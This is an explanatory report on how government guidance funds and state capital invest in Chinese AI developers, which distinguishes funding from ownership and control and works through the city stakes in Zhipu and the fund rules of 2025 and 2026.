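# State capital and government guidance funds in Chinese AI developers

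## Chinese AI developers and the difference between funding, owning and controlling them

About ten organisations do most of the work on large AI models in China. Some are start-ups, some are divisions of big internet companies and a few are government institutes. Their money comes from founders, venture capital, stock markets and the profits of older businesses. The state also invests through city and provincial funds, a national AI fund and state-owned enterprises.

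Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals annually before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to a count by the data firm PitchBook cited in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). This count does not measure state control, because it does not show how much of each company the government investor got or what rights came with the shares.

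The difference between funding, owning and controlling a developer matters, for example, to the idea of an international project in which several states would develop advanced AI together, each contributing staff, computing power, models or whole laboratories. Members of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, mainly contribute money from their own budgets, but in AI the best staff and models are mostly inside companies. A government that offers a laboratory is promising its researchers, code, data, chips and legal title, and the other members would want to know whether it can deliver them. Beijing can transfer a laboratory that it owns, but where a city fund owns 2% of one, Beijing would have to buy the rest, persuade the owners or order the transfer. An order might secure the computers but cause the researchers to resign.

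### The developers in December 2026

Many of the models below are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, makes the V series, and released V4.1-Flash-1017 in October, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it.
- Moonshot, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Kimi K3, which came out in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Moonshot is a private start-up with venture and corporate investors.
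- Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and released GLM-5.2 this summer, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Its shares trade in Hong Kong. The founders' group is the largest holder, and several local-government funds have small stakes.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, also has shares trading in Hong Kong. It released its M4 language model in December, as Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, reported.
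- StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models. It is a private start-up with local-government funds among its investors.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, one of the most widely adapted open-weight families. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.
- ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the Doubao assistant, which had over 382 million monthly users by the count in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). It is a private company with large foreign shareholders.
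- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes Hunyuan. Its shares trade in Hong Kong.
- Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.
- The state institutes, chiefly the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, publish research models such as Shanghai's Intern series. Governments set them up and fund them, and they have no shareholders.

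The list of Chinese AI developers is still growing. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that are building their own models. The newcomers include the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan.

These developers differ in how much they need outside money. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at only about $2 billion in August, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. None of the three has an older business to pay for its chips, unlike Tencent and Alibaba, whose combined capital spending on AI was about 120 billion yuan in a single quarter (though even Alibaba announced a sale of new shares to help pay for it). DeepSeek's founder refused outside money for years, as Lazarus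 recounts, and the company took its first outside investment only in 2026. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reported that by October it was raising at least $12 billion more with Tencent's backing. A state fund therefore has more bargaining power with a start-up than with Tencent.

### Money, shares, votes and power

News reports tend to run together four relations that an investor can have to a laboratory.

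An investor funds a laboratory when the laboratory receives the investor's money. Buying shares from an earlier investor doesn't count as funding, because the money goes to the seller.

A shareholder legally owns a fraction of the company and has a claim on its dividends and on the sale price if the company is bought.

Shareholders with votes have a say in what the shareholders' meeting decides, above all who sits on the board. Votes are usually proportional to shares, but a company's charter can give the founder's shares extra votes, and shareholders can sign an agreement to vote as a block.

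Whoever controls a firm can make it withhold a model or move its staff, for example. That control can come from a majority of the votes or from power over a licence the firm needs to operate.

An invented case shows how funding, ownership, voting power and government authority can lie with different parties. A city puts 99 million yuan into a 100-million-yuan fund run by a private manager. The fund buys 10 of the 100 shares in a laboratory called Lantern. The city owns none of those shares directly, although it supplied nearly all the money for them. Lantern's founder has 40 shares with ten votes each, and every other share has one vote. The fund therefore owns 10% of Lantern but has only 10 of the 460 votes, or about 2%, and the founder, with 400, can outvote it. A ministry that has never invested in Lantern then tells it to delay its next model, and Lantern complies.

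Lazarus reports that in late April 2026, China's top economic planning body quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital in their funding rounds without the government's clearance. The planning body didn't need shares in any of the three to give this instruction, because the government has authority over companies in China.

Five government bodies come up again and again in this subject:

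- The State Council is China's cabinet. The premier leads it, and it sets national AI policy.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning body in the story above. It steers investment and reviews some foreign deals.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy for technology and telecoms.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as the shareholder in the companies that the central government owns.
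- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, including the chatbots that companies offer to the public. It doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission.

### Who stands behind a shareholder's name

Much of the state's money reaches laboratories through limited partnerships, in which a general partner makes the decisions, often while contributing very little money, and the limited partners supply the capital and stay out of management. The Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a Zhipu shareholder, is one example. Its only limited partner, with 99%, is the city's guidance fund (a public fund meant to draw in other investors and steer them towards favoured industries). Its two general partners hold 0.5% each. One belongs to the city's state-capital company and the other to Qiming, a private venture-capital firm, which therefore has a formal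 role in managing money that is almost entirely public.

The guidance fund's look-through stake in Zhipu was 1.96% just before Zhipu's shares began trading in January 2026. This is its 99% share of the Beijing fund multiplied by that fund's 1.98% stake in Zhipu. The figure is a fair measure of whose money is at risk but a poor guide to who controls the votes, because the general partners run the Beijing fund, which casts them.

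Founders use the same arrangement. Before Zhipu's listing, a partnership for its staff held 9.8% of the company. Zhipu's chairman held about 30% of that partnership but, as its only general partner, cast all of its votes.

A state-owned enterprise is a company in which a central or local government holds the controlling stake. Provinces, cities and even urban districts have their own state-asset offices, often with the same name as the national SASAC, so "SASAC" at the end of an ownership chain may mean the government of one Beijing district. A small investment by a state-owned enterprise doesn't make the recipient state-owned. Zhuhai Huafa Group, which the southern city of Zhuhai controls, invested in Zhipu in March 2025, according to a Caixin Global timeline (2025). It ended up with about 2% of the company, and Zhipu's founders kept control.

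Offshore holding structures make ownership harder to trace. Investors buy shares in a parent company abroad, typically in the Cayman Islands, and the parent owns a subsidiary in China. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in some internet businesses, so the company with the Chinese licences often formally belongs to a few Chinese citizens, frequently founders or senior staff. They sign contracts that transfer its profits and management to the subsidiary. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have Cayman parents. The Chinese register lists the licensed company's few formal owners but not the investors. This would divide Beijing's contribution to a pooled project, because the investors' title is in the Caymans while most of the researchers and many of the computers are in China, within reach of Chinese officials. Zhipu's structure is simpler because the company its investors own is Chinese.

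### What the register recorded about Beijing's stake in Zhipu

The register can be misleading even for a Chinese company. *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* (Shen, November 2024) reported, citing a corporate database, that the Beijing fund had invested 465,090 yuan (about $65,000) for 1.49% of Zhipu.

The 465,090 yuan is an amount of registered capital, the nominal capital that a Chinese company enters in the register. It can't be the price of the 1.49% stake, because that would value the whole company at about 31 million yuan, or a little over $4 million, and a "unicorn" is a start-up worth at least $1 billion. Registered capital determines each investor's percentage. An investor who pays more than the nominal amount, as nearly every investor in a successful start-up does, gets no larger entry in the register, and the excess goes into the company's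 reserves. Shen also gives Zhipu's total registered capital after the deal, about 31.07 million yuan. The 465,090 yuan is just under 1.5% of that, which matches the reported stake.

The fund paid 200 million yuan, or 430 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. At that price Zhipu was worth about 13.4 billion yuan, so the press figure was too low by a factor of 430.

The nominal capital recorded for an investor is a poor guide to how much it paid. The fund invested another 200 million yuan in the spring of 2025 (Caixin Global dates this to April). Because Zhipu's valuation had risen, the money this time bought only 330,484 yuan of nominal capital.

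| | Nominal capital acquired | Price paid | Price per yuan of nominal capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase, registered November 2024 | 465,090 yuan | 200 million yuan | 430 yuan |
| Second purchase, spring 2025 | 330,484 yuan | 200 million yuan | 605 yuan |
| Total | 795,574 yuan | 400 million yuan | 503 yuan |

Percentages also go out of date. The fund's investment stayed at 400 million yuan, but its stake fell from 1.98% to 1.81% when Zhipu sold new shares to the public in January 2026. In July Zhipu placed another HK$31.41 billion of new shares, a deal on which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advised. This reduced the percentage held by any shareholder who didn't buy more.

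The same deal can also be counted twice. Zhipu announced an investment from state-run AI funds in March 2024 but did not give the sum (TechNode, 2024). Shen treats the November register entry as additional capital, but the two purchases in the table add up exactly to the fund's whole holding just before the listing. The March and November investments were therefore the same 200 million yuan, unless the fund bought a third block and sold it before the listing.

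## Government guidance funds, how they work and what they have achieved

Government guidance funds are public funds meant to attract other investors to favoured industries. Chinese regulations include them in the wider category of "government investment funds". The General Office of the State Council (2025), the cabinet's secretariat, defined these as funds that a government at any level establishes through its budget, alone or with outside investors, and that use market methods such as buying shares. Industry funds try to build up production chains, such as those for chips, while venture capital funds back young technology companies.

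A government guidance fund buys shares in companies, so it takes part in both their gains and their losses. A subsidy gives the government no shares to sell if the company succeeds. For example, the Chinese AI start-up iDeepWise won a competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash and 20 million yuan in research subsidies over three years, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A state bank that lends to a start-up expects repayment with interest on fixed dates, and it earns only the interest even if the start-up becomes worth billions. Ordinary venture funds also buy shares, but they only have to make money, while a guidance fund must also serve a policy, such as bringing chip factories to one city. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) traces many of the funds' troubles to the conflict between making money and serving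 policy.

### From the budget to the company

The money starts in a government budget. *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025), from Fujian province's finance department (福建省财政厅), lists three budgets that can supply it: the general budget, which is mostly tax revenue; the budget that receives income from land sales; and the budget that collects profits from state-owned enterprises.

The finance department can pay the fund directly, or it can give the money to a state-owned enterprise that invests it on the government's behalf. Under Chongqing's rules (重庆市人民政府办公厅, *重庆市国有投资基金管理暂行办法*, 2026), money that goes through an enterprise still counts in principle as government money if the government earmarked it for the fund. A shareholder list may therefore name a state-owned enterprise even when the money came from a city budget.

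Many guidance funds are funds of funds, which invest in other funds (sub-funds) instead of directly in companies. The manager of a sub-fund takes the government's contribution, raises the rest elsewhere and buys shares in companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that 73% of the money that government funds invested went through intermediate funds. They had to trace the money through four layers to connect more than 90% of it to operating companies.

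The outside money is called "social capital" (社会资本). It can come from state-owned enterprises and state banks as well as private investors, because the term covers everything that does not come directly from a government budget. Most guidance funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their capital from social capital, according to Luong and colleagues. They quote a Chinese commentator on the first phase of the national chip fund, which had no private investors. The finance ministry held 25.95%, an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank 23.07% and the state tobacco company 14.42%.

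In their latest round, in January 2026, Shanghai's industry funds of funds chose six AI sub-funds and planned to invest about 1.57 billion yuan in them, according to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The "amplification factor" was about 5.8, so the six would have about 9.1 billion yuan in all, with 17% coming from Shanghai.

An invented sub-fund with similar proportions shows what a city gets for its money.

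1. The city puts 1 billion yuan into a fund of funds, whose rules cap its share of any sub-fund at 20%.
2. The fund of funds commits 200 million yuan to a sub-fund with a target of 1 billion. The sub-fund's manager raises 500 million from state-owned enterprises and a state bank, and 300 million from private investors.
3. The sub-fund pays 100 million yuan for new shares in a laboratory. The deal values the laboratory at 2.5 billion yuan, so the sub-fund owns 4% of it.
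4. The city's look-through stake is 20% of that 4%, or 0.8%. All the state-linked investors together have a look-through stake of 2.8%. The sub-fund's manager casts the votes of the whole 4%.

The city would report a fivefold amplification, although each yuan from its budget attracted only 1.5 yuan of private money.

Caps vary in practice. Qingdao raised its cap to 50% in 2020, according to Luong and colleagues. Xiamen set a 70% cap for one venture fund in *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (厦门市人民政府办公厅, 2025).

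Officials' control over fund managers also varies. Beraja and colleagues describe a typical fund in which a government agency is the general partner and keeps a veto. Luong and colleagues found that state investment companies and independent professionals also fill that role. They quote a 2019 report by Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that tracks investment funds. It found that finance or state-asset departments attended investment decisions as observers in 31% of guidance funds, had the final say in 29%, and held seats on the investment committee in 25%. These figures measure influence over which companies a fund backs, not over what those companies do afterwards.

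### The conditions that come with the money

A local reinvestment quota (返投) requires a fund to invest a set share of its money in the sponsoring city or province. Luong and colleagues cite a consultant who compared more than 60 local funds in 2017. Many required 50% and some 40%, down from the usual 70% a few years earlier. In the invented example, a manager with a 50% quota would have to find 500 million yuan of investments in one city. That is hard in a city with few AI companies, and some managers have responded by backing firms that barely qualified.

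Cities want the companies they fund to contribute to the local economy. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, Liang Sumin, a partner at an investment bank that works with state investors, describes deals that come with calculations of jobs, taxes, GDP and fixed assets. A founder who wants such money has a reason to open a subsidiary in the city or move the headquarters there, and one who seeks money from three cities may end up with three offices. A city that paid for local jobs at an AI laboratory would also have a reason to object if the central government later wanted to move the laboratory's staff into an international project.

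A buy-back clause requires the company or its founder to repurchase the investor's shares if the company misses a target, typically a stock-market listing by a certain date. Suppose the sub-fund in the example invested its 100 million yuan on the condition that the founder would return it with 8% simple interest a year if the laboratory had not listed within five years. The founder would then owe 140 million yuan if the laboratory missed the deadline. The clause protects officials from being accused of losing public money, but it makes the shares resemble a loan and gives the founder a reason to prefer a product that sells soon to research that may take a decade. Luong and colleagues quote Chinese researchers who complained that some guidance funds were still making such loans, calling them "debt disguised as equity" (明股实债).

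Funds also have an end date, by which the manager has to sell the shares and return the money. The manager can sell them on the stock market, to another company or to another fund. KrASIA gives the example of E-Town Capital, the investment company of a Beijing development zone. In 2009 E-Town put up land to finance a factory for the display maker BOE, and by 2015 it had sold its BOE stake and recovered 5 billion yuan. Deadlines favour companies that can list soon and make a city's stake in a laboratory temporary. A government that wanted to contribute a laboratory to an international project in 2030 could not rely on shares that its funds had to sell in 2028.

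Officials worry about being blamed for losses. According to Liang, many state investments need approval from the local Party leadership at a "secretary-level meeting". A former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues says state-owned enterprises like to put money into guidance funds because, if the fund loses money, the enterprise was following government policy, whereas it would have to answer for choosing a private fund that lost money. This caution pushes money towards established companies. A state financial outlet reported in 2018 that about 74% of guidance-fund investments went to companies in the expansion or mature stage and only 6% to seed-stage companies.

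### From the first funds to the rules of 2025 and 2026

Central agencies and a few local governments set up the first guidance funds in the early 2000s. The boom came after a 2014 change to the budget law. According to KrASIA, the change let higher-level authorities take back money that a local government had left idle for more than two years, and guidance funds gave local governments a place to put that money. Local and provincial governments created an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, by Beraja and colleagues' count. The pace fell to 115 a year from 2019, as the economy slowed and regulators tightened the rules.

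By then the state had become the main source of Chinese venture capital. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (杨, 2025) reported that investors with some state ownership supplied over 80% of the capital committed to the industry in the first half of 2024. A partner at the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital gave KrASIA a much lower figure for yuan funds, 41% in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. The 80% includes investors in which the state holds only a minority stake, which may explain part of the gap.

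In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council issued the first national guidance devoted to these funds. It told governments not to set up funds to attract companies to their area. It encouraged them to lower or abolish reinvestment quotas but did not require this, so a city can still keep one. Assessors should judge a fund over its whole life, not by the loss on a single project, and managers who did their work properly should not be liable when an investment fails. Officials may send observers but must not use administrative means to interfere in particular investments. However, the guidance requires Party leadership throughout the management of the funds, which leaves open a channel for influence.

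A year later, the NDRC and three ministries issued rules on where the funds may invest (国家发展改革委, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, 2026). Funds must invest in industries that national catalogues list as encouraged. Each province draws up its own list of priority fields, which it may in principle change only once a year. The development and reform office at the same level of government gives an opinion on each new fund's fields. Funds may not guarantee companies' debts, trade in derivatives, or add to hidden local debt by disguising loans as equity.

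Two other prohibitions affect how much power a fund can gain over an AI developer. A fund may not buy publicly traded shares, except in mergers, private placements and strategic allocations that its founding plan provides for. A city fund that wants a larger stake in a listed developer therefore can't buy shares on the exchange. A fund also may not make investments that carry unlimited liability. General partners have unlimited liability under Chinese law, so a government fund has to invest in a sub-fund as a limited partner, without the right to manage it.

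The NDRC also issued rules for scoring the funds' choices. Compliance with policy accounts for 60% of the score, and generative AI is on the list of future industries the government wants funds to support, according to 环球网's *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026).

In June 2026 the General Office tightened supervision of all private investment funds, including guidance funds (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds*, 2026). *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026), an analysis by the rating agency Dagong, explains that counties and urban districts in principle may not set up new government funds, and that provinces must push similar existing funds to merge. The General Office also announced rules for agreements under which founders compensate investors when a company misses its targets (对赌协议), which include buy-back clauses.

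A fund in Bayan Obo, a mining district in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what the General Office wanted to stop. The district published the fund's rules in March 2026 (包头市白云鄂博矿区人民政府, *包头市白云鄂博矿区产业高质量发展基金管理办法*, 2026). The district provided 49.5 million of the fund's 50 million yuan and the manager provided the rest, so the fund had attracted almost no outside money at the fund level.

Local governments must now manage their funds on the principle that whoever initiates and approves a fund is responsible for it (周 and 胡, 2026, *国务院办公厅私募基金新政解读*, a commentary by the law firm Han Kun). This is in tension with the tolerance for losses that the General Office urged in January 2025, and officials may well conclude that refusing risky investments is still safest. Shanghai's state-asset office has tried to resolve this tension for the enterprises it supervises, with trial rules on when their fund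 staff are exempt from liability (上海市国资委, 2026, *《关于进一步推动市国资委监管企业私募股权投资基金高质量发展的指导意见》政策解读*).

### The national venture capital guidance fund

The central government launched its own venture fund on 26 December 2025, with 100 billion yuan of central money and aiming to mobilise 1 trillion, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The NDRC and the finance ministry initiated it. It is separate from the national AI fund, which the central government set up in January 2025.

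The fund has three tiers. A national fund company invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and officials expect these to support more than 600 sub-funds. Each regional fund has over 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green* (2025). If the full trillion yuan were raised and went into 600 sub-funds, they would average about 1.7 billion yuan each.

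The national venture capital guidance fund avoids several of the problems of local funds. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reported that the fund has a life of 20 years, does not require local reinvestment, and will put at least 70% of its capital into seed or early-stage companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek are past that stage, so the fund is a poor source of money for them, but it may well own part of the companies that succeed them.

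Officials said professional institutions would manage the investments and the government would only set the policy direction. However, the national fund company has a link to the government through its president, Huo Fupeng, who also directs an NDRC research centre on innovation.

### How much money the funds hold

Published totals for guidance funds range from 4.5 to almost 13 trillion yuan. They differ mainly in what they count.

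Governments announce a target when they register a fund. The capital a fund has raised is usually much smaller, and it includes money from outside investors. Luong and colleagues, using Zero2IPO's data, reported 4.76 trillion yuan raised by early 2020 against a target of 11 trillion. CSET, also using Zero2IPO's data, later reported 6.51 trillion raised by 2022 against a target of 12.84 trillion. The amount raised, or at least the amount Zero2IPO had recorded, therefore grew by 1.75 trillion.

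The $912 billion figure is the total capital of 1,863 funds across all industries. It comes from Beraja and colleagues and became widely known through a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. At the exchange rate CSET used, it is about 6.3 trillion yuan, close to the 6.51 trillion figure.

*新规破解科创投资痛点*, a Lianhe Ratings report (张, 2026), gives a total of 6.44 trillion yuan committed as of 2024. 杨 quotes a figure of about 4.5 trillion yuan under management in mid-2024. The difference could arise because investors often pay in the money they have committed over several years, although the two counts may also cover different funds.

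| Date | What the figure counts | Funds | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Capital raised | 1,741 | 4.76 trillion yuan | Luong and colleagues |
| 2022 | Capital raised | 2,107 | 6.51 trillion yuan | CSET |
| Mid-2023 | Total capital of the funds studied | 1,863 | $912 billion | Beraja and colleagues |
| Mid-2024 | Capital under management | over 2,000 | about 4.5 trillion yuan | 杨 |
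| 2024 | Capital committed | 2,023 | 6.44 trillion yuan | 张 |

These totals include social capital, so they do not show how much governments spent from their budgets. They may also count some money twice, because guidance funds invest in one another.

The amount invested in AI is much smaller. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $19 million per firm. (They found 1.4 million AI firms in the company register, which the Stanford summary mistakenly gives as the number of recipients.) Their definition of AI includes robotics, automation and big data, so only a small part of the $184 billion can have gone to developers of large models. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, over 600 times the average investment per firm.

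### Which AI firms the funds back

Beraja and colleagues combined two commercial databases of venture deals with the company register to identify the investments of the 1,863 government funds and, for comparison, 331,302 investments by private funds. They counted a company as an AI firm if its registered business description contained a relevant keyword, and measured its output by the amount of software it produced.

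Government funds backed firms that looked weaker than those private funds chose. By the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as the average government-backed firm. The government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023.

That growth rate makes the government funds look better because their firms started with less software. A firm that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds 24 programs instead of 10. The privately backed firms did end up with more software in total. The number of programs is also a poor measure of the quality of a large language model.

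Beraja and colleagues found that the government invested first in about 71% of the 4,115 AI firms that took money from both government and private funds. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund, and this difference was greatest for firms that had produced little software. The researchers suggest that private investors treat a government's choice of a firm as information, perhaps about which firms suit coming policies.

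The order of the investments doesn't prove that government money attracted private money. Government funds may just invest at an earlier stage, and the private funds might have invested anyway. The 71% also leaves out the 5,508 firms, more than half of the 9,623, that took government money but never received any from a private fund.

The study can't show whether officials interfere in firms, because it has no data on board seats, vetoes or instructions to managers. A firm could grow fast because officials leave it alone or because they help it get permits and customers.

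### Whether fund managers want the government's money

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) addresses the question of interference more directly, through an experiment conducted in 2019. Working with Zero2IPO, the researchers surveyed 688 fund managers, 43% of those they had asked, who together managed nearly $1 trillion. Each manager rated 20 profiles of hypothetical investors. The researchers randomly varied the profiles' features, including government ties, to isolate the effect of those ties from that of an investor's size or location. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

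On average, the managers gave lower ratings to investors with government ties. Private managers accounted for the whole effect, as the ties made no difference to managers that were partly government-owned. The dislike was strongest among private managers with the best records, and it was stronger in new technology industries than in industries that the state dominates.

Managers were most averse to central agencies as investors, but were neutral or even slightly favourable towards local governments. Colonnelli and colleagues point out that local governments can help young companies with approvals and taxes. In follow-up surveys, the managers' main complaint about government investors was political interference in investment decisions.

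The experiment is good evidence that successful private managers expect interference and see it as a drawback. It does not measure how often interference happens or whether it reaches the companies they invest in. The managers were choosing investors for their funds, and a laboratory founder choosing a shareholder may see things differently. The managers also answered several years before Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek were founded.

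The two studies are compatible because they concern different relationships with the government. Private funds often follow the government into a company but dislike having it as an investor in their own funds. A private fund that buys shares alongside a city fund may benefit from the city's goodwill towards the company while still working for its own investors, whereas a manager who accepts the city's money has to work for the city.

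### The case for and against the funds

Supporters can fairly compare guidance funds with the earlier approach, in which Chinese governments often gave cash to companies that officials had picked. With a guidance fund, a professional manager can choose the companies, the other investors have a reason to object to waste, and the government gets shares that it can sell. Luong and colleagues document the funds' failures at length but still judge them very likely better than cash handouts or direct state ownership. The funds can also wait longer for returns than most private investors can.

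State investment has had some successes. Shenzhen's 10-billion-yuan fund of funds for very young companies had backed more than 80 sub-funds by April 2024, according to KrASIA. These had invested in nearly 1,000 start-ups, of which 161 were worth over $100 million and six over $1 billion. The BOE factory drew suppliers to Beijing, and the resulting industrial park has about 20,000 workers. But nobody knows how many of these companies would have found money elsewhere.

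The case against guidance funds rests largely on the government's own audits, many of which Luong and colleagues collected. In 2018 the National Audit Office examined a sample of provincial venture funds and found that one in six had never made an investment. Auditors in Shandong reported in 2016 that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance-fund money had gone into loans, asset-management products and similar uses. In Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects one sub-fund had backed fell short of expectations, and 8 were in court by the time the sub-fund withdrew.

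The funds have also done poorly at their main task, attracting private money. In four Shandong funds, the government and provincial state-owned enterprises supplied over 80% of the capital. Good managers may avoid such funds, which fits the experiment by Colonnelli and colleagues. The researchers also found that fund managers with some government ownership earned a median return of 23% a year, compared with 31% for private managers, though the two groups may have invested in different things.

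Most of those audits are from before 2020, but some official complaints are more recent. In its June 2026 document, the General Office stated that some private funds had become tools of crime and hidden corruption, wording that 王 and 张 (2026), in *私募基金迎“全周期”顶层设计*, called unprecedented in its severity. The General Office also complained that some of the bodies behind government funds were neglecting their duties as investors. A defender of the funds could reply that the rules have changed since the audits. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* similarly argues that critics who dwell on the corruption in China's chip funds overlook a recent change of strategy.

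Much of this dispute is about whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, and there is little evidence on that. Beraja and colleagues, whose results are the most favourable to the funds, write that it remains to be shown whether the innovation the funds produced was worth the investment.

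## Local governments as shareholders in Zhipu and StepFun

A laboratory's founders can resist interference from a government investor if the investor's stake is small and the founders control the vote. Both conditions can be checked for Zhipu (registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology), because a listed company must publish its share count, its large shareholders and its founders' voting agreements. Government investors from six cities bought stakes in Zhipu between March 2024 and July 2025.

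### What the cities paid and what they wanted

| Date | Investor | Government behind it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 and spring 2025 | Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | City of Beijing | 400 million yuan in two purchases |
| November 2024 (register entry) | A Shenzhen government fund | City of Shenzhen | The register gives no price |
| March 2025 | Hangzhou City Investment Group's industry fund, Shangcheng Capital and others | City of Hangzhou and one of its districts | Over 1 billion yuan |
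| March 2025 | Huafa Group | City of Zhuhai | 500 million yuan |
| March 2025 | An investor from Chengdu's high-tech zone | Development zone of the city of Chengdu | 300 million yuan |
| July 2025 | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group | Pudong district of Shanghai | 1 billion yuan, in instalments |

The cities other than Shenzhen invested about 3.2 billion yuan in Zhipu. Zhipu had raised more than 10 billion yuan in total by July 2025, according to Caixin Global, so these cities had supplied at most about a third of its funding.

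Beijing wanted to keep Zhipu's headquarters, and the other cities wanted to attract some of its business. Zhipu said Hangzhou's money would pay for work on its GLM models and help companies in Zhejiang province and the wider Yangtze delta adopt AI. Chengdu had local results to show by the time Zhipu listed. According to the headline of Sina's *智谱AI上市首日涨超13%,四川籍创始人已在川落地两大AI项目* (2026), a Sichuan-born founder had set up two AI projects in the province, of which Chengdu is the capital.

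Zhipu announced the investment at its developer conference in Shanghai. It had already received the first instalment, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*. Zhangjiang Group develops a large science park in Pudong, so it gains if AI companies rent space there. Huafa is a conglomerate best known for property, and a stake in an AI developer also gives it a way into a growing industry.

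These were hopes and announcements. A reinvestment quota would have made some of them binding, but the sums were small for a company trying to satisfy six cities at once. A typical buy-back clause would have stopped applying on 8 January 2026, when Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong.

### How much of Zhipu the cities own

Just before Zhipu's listing, the Beijing fund held 1.98% of the company and Huafa held about 2%. The other cities' stakes can be estimated from the price they probably paid.

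Zhipu had 402.8 million shares before its listing, based on the total in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) minus the shares sold in the listing. Each share has a nominal value of 0.1 yuan, so the company's registered capital was 40.28 million yuan. In the spring of 2025, the Beijing fund paid 605 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, which values the company at about 24.4 billion yuan. At that valuation, Huafa's 500 million yuan would buy 2.05%, which matches its actual stake. At the same price, Chengdu would have held 1.2%, Hangzhou and Shanghai 4.1% each, and all five cities together about 13.5% before the listing.

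That estimate is probably too high. In Hong Kong, anyone who holds 5% or more of one class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it. For Zhipu's H shares, which trade in Hong Kong, 5% was about 10.8 million shares at the listing, or 2.4% of the company. The threshold for its unlisted shares was only slightly higher. ET Net (2026), a Hong Kong financial data service, lists no city investor under its own name among the major holders for 8 January. A single Hangzhou investor with 4.1% would normally have had to appear there. The Hangzhou and Shanghai investments were therefore probably either split among several holders or smaller than estimated.

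JSC International Investment Fund SPC held 2.72%, more than the Beijing fund, but ET Net doesn't identify who is behind it. Classifying the stake as state or private money would therefore be a guess, and counting it as state money could change the total.

The private investors are easier to find. On the same date, the venture-capital firm Legend Capital held 6.16%, Meituan 3.91%, and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, 3.65%. Legend manages other people's money, so its stake may include some public capital. The largest holder was the founders' group, with 133.0 million shares, or just under 30% of the company in July 2026.

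### How new shares shrink an early stake

Zhipu has issued new shares several times in 2026. It sold 37.4 million at HK$116.20 in its January listing, which valued it at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). In February it issued another 5.6 million under an option that let the banks sell extra shares. On 13 July it sold all 19.78 million shares on offer in a placing (a sale of new shares to selected investors) at HK$1,588 each, according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). By September the share price had fallen a long way, and a second placing of 21.97 million shares brought HK$714 each, according to Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026).

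DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported in June that Zhipu also wants to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million new shares in Shanghai. The table tracks the Beijing fund's roughly 7.96 million shares and the founders' 133.0 million through these sales, assuming neither has bought or sold any.

| | Total shares | Beijing fund | Founders' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the January listing | 402.8 million | 1.98% | 33.0% |
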